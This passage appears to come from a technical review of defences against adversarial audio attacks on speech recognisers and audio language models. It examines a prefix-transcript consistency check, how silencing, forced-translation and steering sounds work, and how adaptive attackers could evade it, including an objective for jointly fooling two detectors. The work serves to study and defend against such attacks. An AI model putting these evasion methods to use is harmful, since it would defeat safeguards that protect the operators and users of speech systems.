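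A rule could flag any clip loud enough to be speech with no transcript, but it would also flag music and slamming doors, and an attacker could evade it by letting a few words through. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, trained sounds to make Whisper stop transcribing within the first few tokens instead of at once. On one small model, this left only 22.5% of transcripts empty but cut their average length by almost half, though the training hadn't converged. If the attack cuts off a clip's transcript after the third word, it may well cut off the first half's transcript at the same point, so that the two still match.

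The two-halves check should do much better here. The right half doesn't contain the sound, so Whisper should transcribe it normally, and the spliced text would then have words that the whole transcript lacks. The attacker could add another copy of the sound later in the recording, but Wong and Shen tried positions within the first second and found that it worked best at the very start.

A perturbation spread over the whole recording would be harder to catch, because comparing segments can't reveal a difference if the recogniser transcribes every segment as silence. In their other exercise, Tramèr and colleagues ask how much distortion is needed to produce an empty transcript, and Carlini and Wagner's results suggest very little.

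Much the same reasoning applies to a sound that makes Whisper translate when its operator has asked for a transcript. Raina and Gales put a 5.12-second sound, with practically no limit on loudness, before French speech. The output was almost always English, with an average probability of 98%. Each clip's output switched to English completely or not at all. A prefix long enough to include the sound and some speech should therefore come out in English, and differ from the full clip's translation only where that depends on later words. The right half alone should come out in French, because it doesn't include the sound.

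Another option is to compare different recognisers, because a sound that silences one may not silence another. Wong and Shen made a sound that silenced a small Whisper model on 95% of clips and a tiny one on none. But Raina and colleagues report that a sound optimised on several models at once can silence more than one of them, so an attacker who expects this comparison could also defeat it.

### Streaming recognisers

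A streaming recogniser transcribes speech while the speaker is still talking, so it is built to produce prefix transcripts. Because it uses little later audio, it gives the same opening words with or without the rest of the recording. The prefix check therefore has the least difference to detect with this kind of recogniser.

Shao and colleagues found that a well-trained streaming model needs little look-ahead. On LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, its word error rate was 3.5% with the full recording, 4.1% with 0.64 seconds of look-ahead and 5.9% with 0.16 seconds.

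With the same model, the operator could transcribe each clip twice, once with full context and once with a short look-ahead, which might work better than cutting the clip. The recogniser keeps all the earlier audio, so no word loses its beginning. For a look-ahead of 0.64 seconds, the published error rates imply that the two transcripts would differ by at most 7% of words on ordinary speech and by at least 32% under attacks designed against the full-context setting. This gap is far wider than for any chunk length in the table.

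Comparing two look-ahead settings probably wouldn't stop an adaptive attacker. When the attack used the same look-ahead as the defence, it got only 13% to 21% of the target words wrong, similar to the 19% on the undefended model under the same noise limit. The comparison would force the attacker to satisfy both settings, but that may not be hard. At a look-ahead of 0.64 seconds, an attack made for two seconds got 18.5% of words wrong, compared with 17.6% for one made for 0.64 seconds. Shao and colleagues suggest drawing the chunks at random, but they report results only for fixed sizes, and random cuts did little to help the original check.

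### Recognisers with a fixed window

Whisper always processes 30 seconds at a time and pads shorter clips with silence. Cutting a four-second clip in half therefore gives the encoder two seconds of speech and 28 of silence instead of four and 26. The transcript of a prefix is still meaningful, and later speech can still affect the opening words because Whisper's attention covers the whole window.

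Pizarro and colleagues tested the check on several recognisers in 2026, using Carlini–Wagner and psychoacoustic attacks that were not designed to evade it. Its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96 on three versions of Whisper, and on two of them it was 0.01 higher than DistriBlock's. The check did about as well on CTC models built on wav2vec 2.0 (0.93 to 0.94), but worse on Transformers (0.85 to 0.91) and on models with recurrent layers (0.81 to 0.83). These figures exclude clips of one or two words, on which the check failed completely.

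The check still works on a modern recogniser in the same sense that it worked on DeepSpeech in 2018. Nobody seems to have run the prefix-matching attack on Whisper, but the same two losses can be defined for it, and there is no evident reason they would be harder to satisfy.

Long recordings cause a different problem. If the software transcribes consecutive 30-second windows, every window that ends before the cut is identical in both runs and should give identical text. Only one of the twenty windows in a ten-minute recording contains the cut, and a command hidden in any of the others would cause no disagreement between the two transcripts. An operator would therefore have to run the check on each window separately.

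### Language models that take audio

A language model that answers spoken questions doesn't necessarily produce a transcript, and playing it half of a question doesn't produce half of the answer. If the audio stops after "What is the capital of", the reply might be a request to repeat the question. Comparing the opening of that reply with the opening of the reply to the full question would therefore flag ordinary users constantly.

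The operator can ask for a transcript instead, which some of these models are mainly built to produce, and the check is then meaningful again. But if the model picks its words partly at random, two runs on the same clip can differ, so the operator has to turn the randomness off or raise the threshold. An attacker may also care only about the model's reply. A perturbation optimised to change what the model does when asked to help might not affect its transcript, in which case both transcripts could be correct and the check would miss the attack.

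That is an inference rather than a measured result. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes sounds that steer these models, but none of the detector studies discussed so far ran the prefix check on such an attack or measured how stable the models' partial transcripts are.

### Adding a second detector

The last option is to pair the prefix check with another detector. If the system blocks a clip only when both detectors flag it, the attacker needs to fool only the weaker one, and fooling the prefix check took about 1 dB. If one flag is enough, the attacker has to fool both, but there are more false alarms. With the thresholds from the DistriBlock experiments, the prefix check flagged 21% of clean clips and DistriBlock's neural network flagged 7%, so the pair would flag between 21% and 28%.

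DistriBlock looks like a useful partner because it is expensive to evade. In the original tests by Pizarro and colleagues, adaptive attacks on its simple version had perturbations averaging 13 dB below the speech, compared with 43 dB for the ordinary attack. The attacker added a penalty for the distance between the clip's uncertainty score and the average for ordinary speech. For a pair with the prefix check, the natural objective would be

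‖δ‖² + c · [loss(x′, t) + loss(x′_pre, t_pre)] + α · |u(x′) − ū|

where u(x′) is the clip's uncertainty score and ū is the average score for ordinary speech. Nobody has published this test. It would show whether the prefix check adds anything to the distortion that DistriBlock already forces.

The closest evidence comes from combining DistriBlock's uncertainty measure with the precision test. The strongest version of this combination forced attackers to make the noise about as loud as the speech. Pizarro and colleagues measured noise by segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which compares speech and noise in short stretches and averages the results in decibels. On the same German model, the ratio fell from 19 dB for the ordinary attack to 14.5 dB for an adaptive attack on DistriBlock alone, which was harder to evade than the precision test alone. Against a simpler combination that used one score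 from each detector, the ratio fell to 8.8 dB, and the AUC was still 0.63.

Combining detectors can therefore force the attacker to use louder perturbations than either detector does alone. How much louder is less certain. The adaptive attacks ran for 1,000 steps per clip and the ordinary ones for 4,000, so a longer search might find quieter perturbations. The figures for DistriBlock alone also differ widely between the two studies. On a similar German model, the earlier adaptive attack ended at −12 dB, compared with 14.5 dB for the later one. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the later attack targeted a different uncertainty measure and left an AUC of 0.69. Even so, a gap of 26 dB suggests that no single attack's noise level should be taken as the level needed to evade detection.

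Results on images are discouraging. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked EMPIR, which takes a majority vote among three networks of different numerical precision. They ran a standard attack on the average of the networks' probabilities and reduced accuracy to 1.5%, though they had expected to need a more careful attack.

Pairing the prefix check with a transcript comparison such as WaveGuard may work better than adding another cut. The WaveGuard paper reports that two of its alterations, which rebuild the audio from a compact description of the speech, held up against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. In an adaptive test of the two checks together, the attacker would add a loss for the rebuilt audio to the losses for the whole clip and the prefix, and average over any random choices. The tester would have to let the noise grow until every clip passed both detectors, then compare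 it with the noise needed to pass WaveGuard alone. If the difference is again about 1 dB, the prefix check adds false alarms but little protection.
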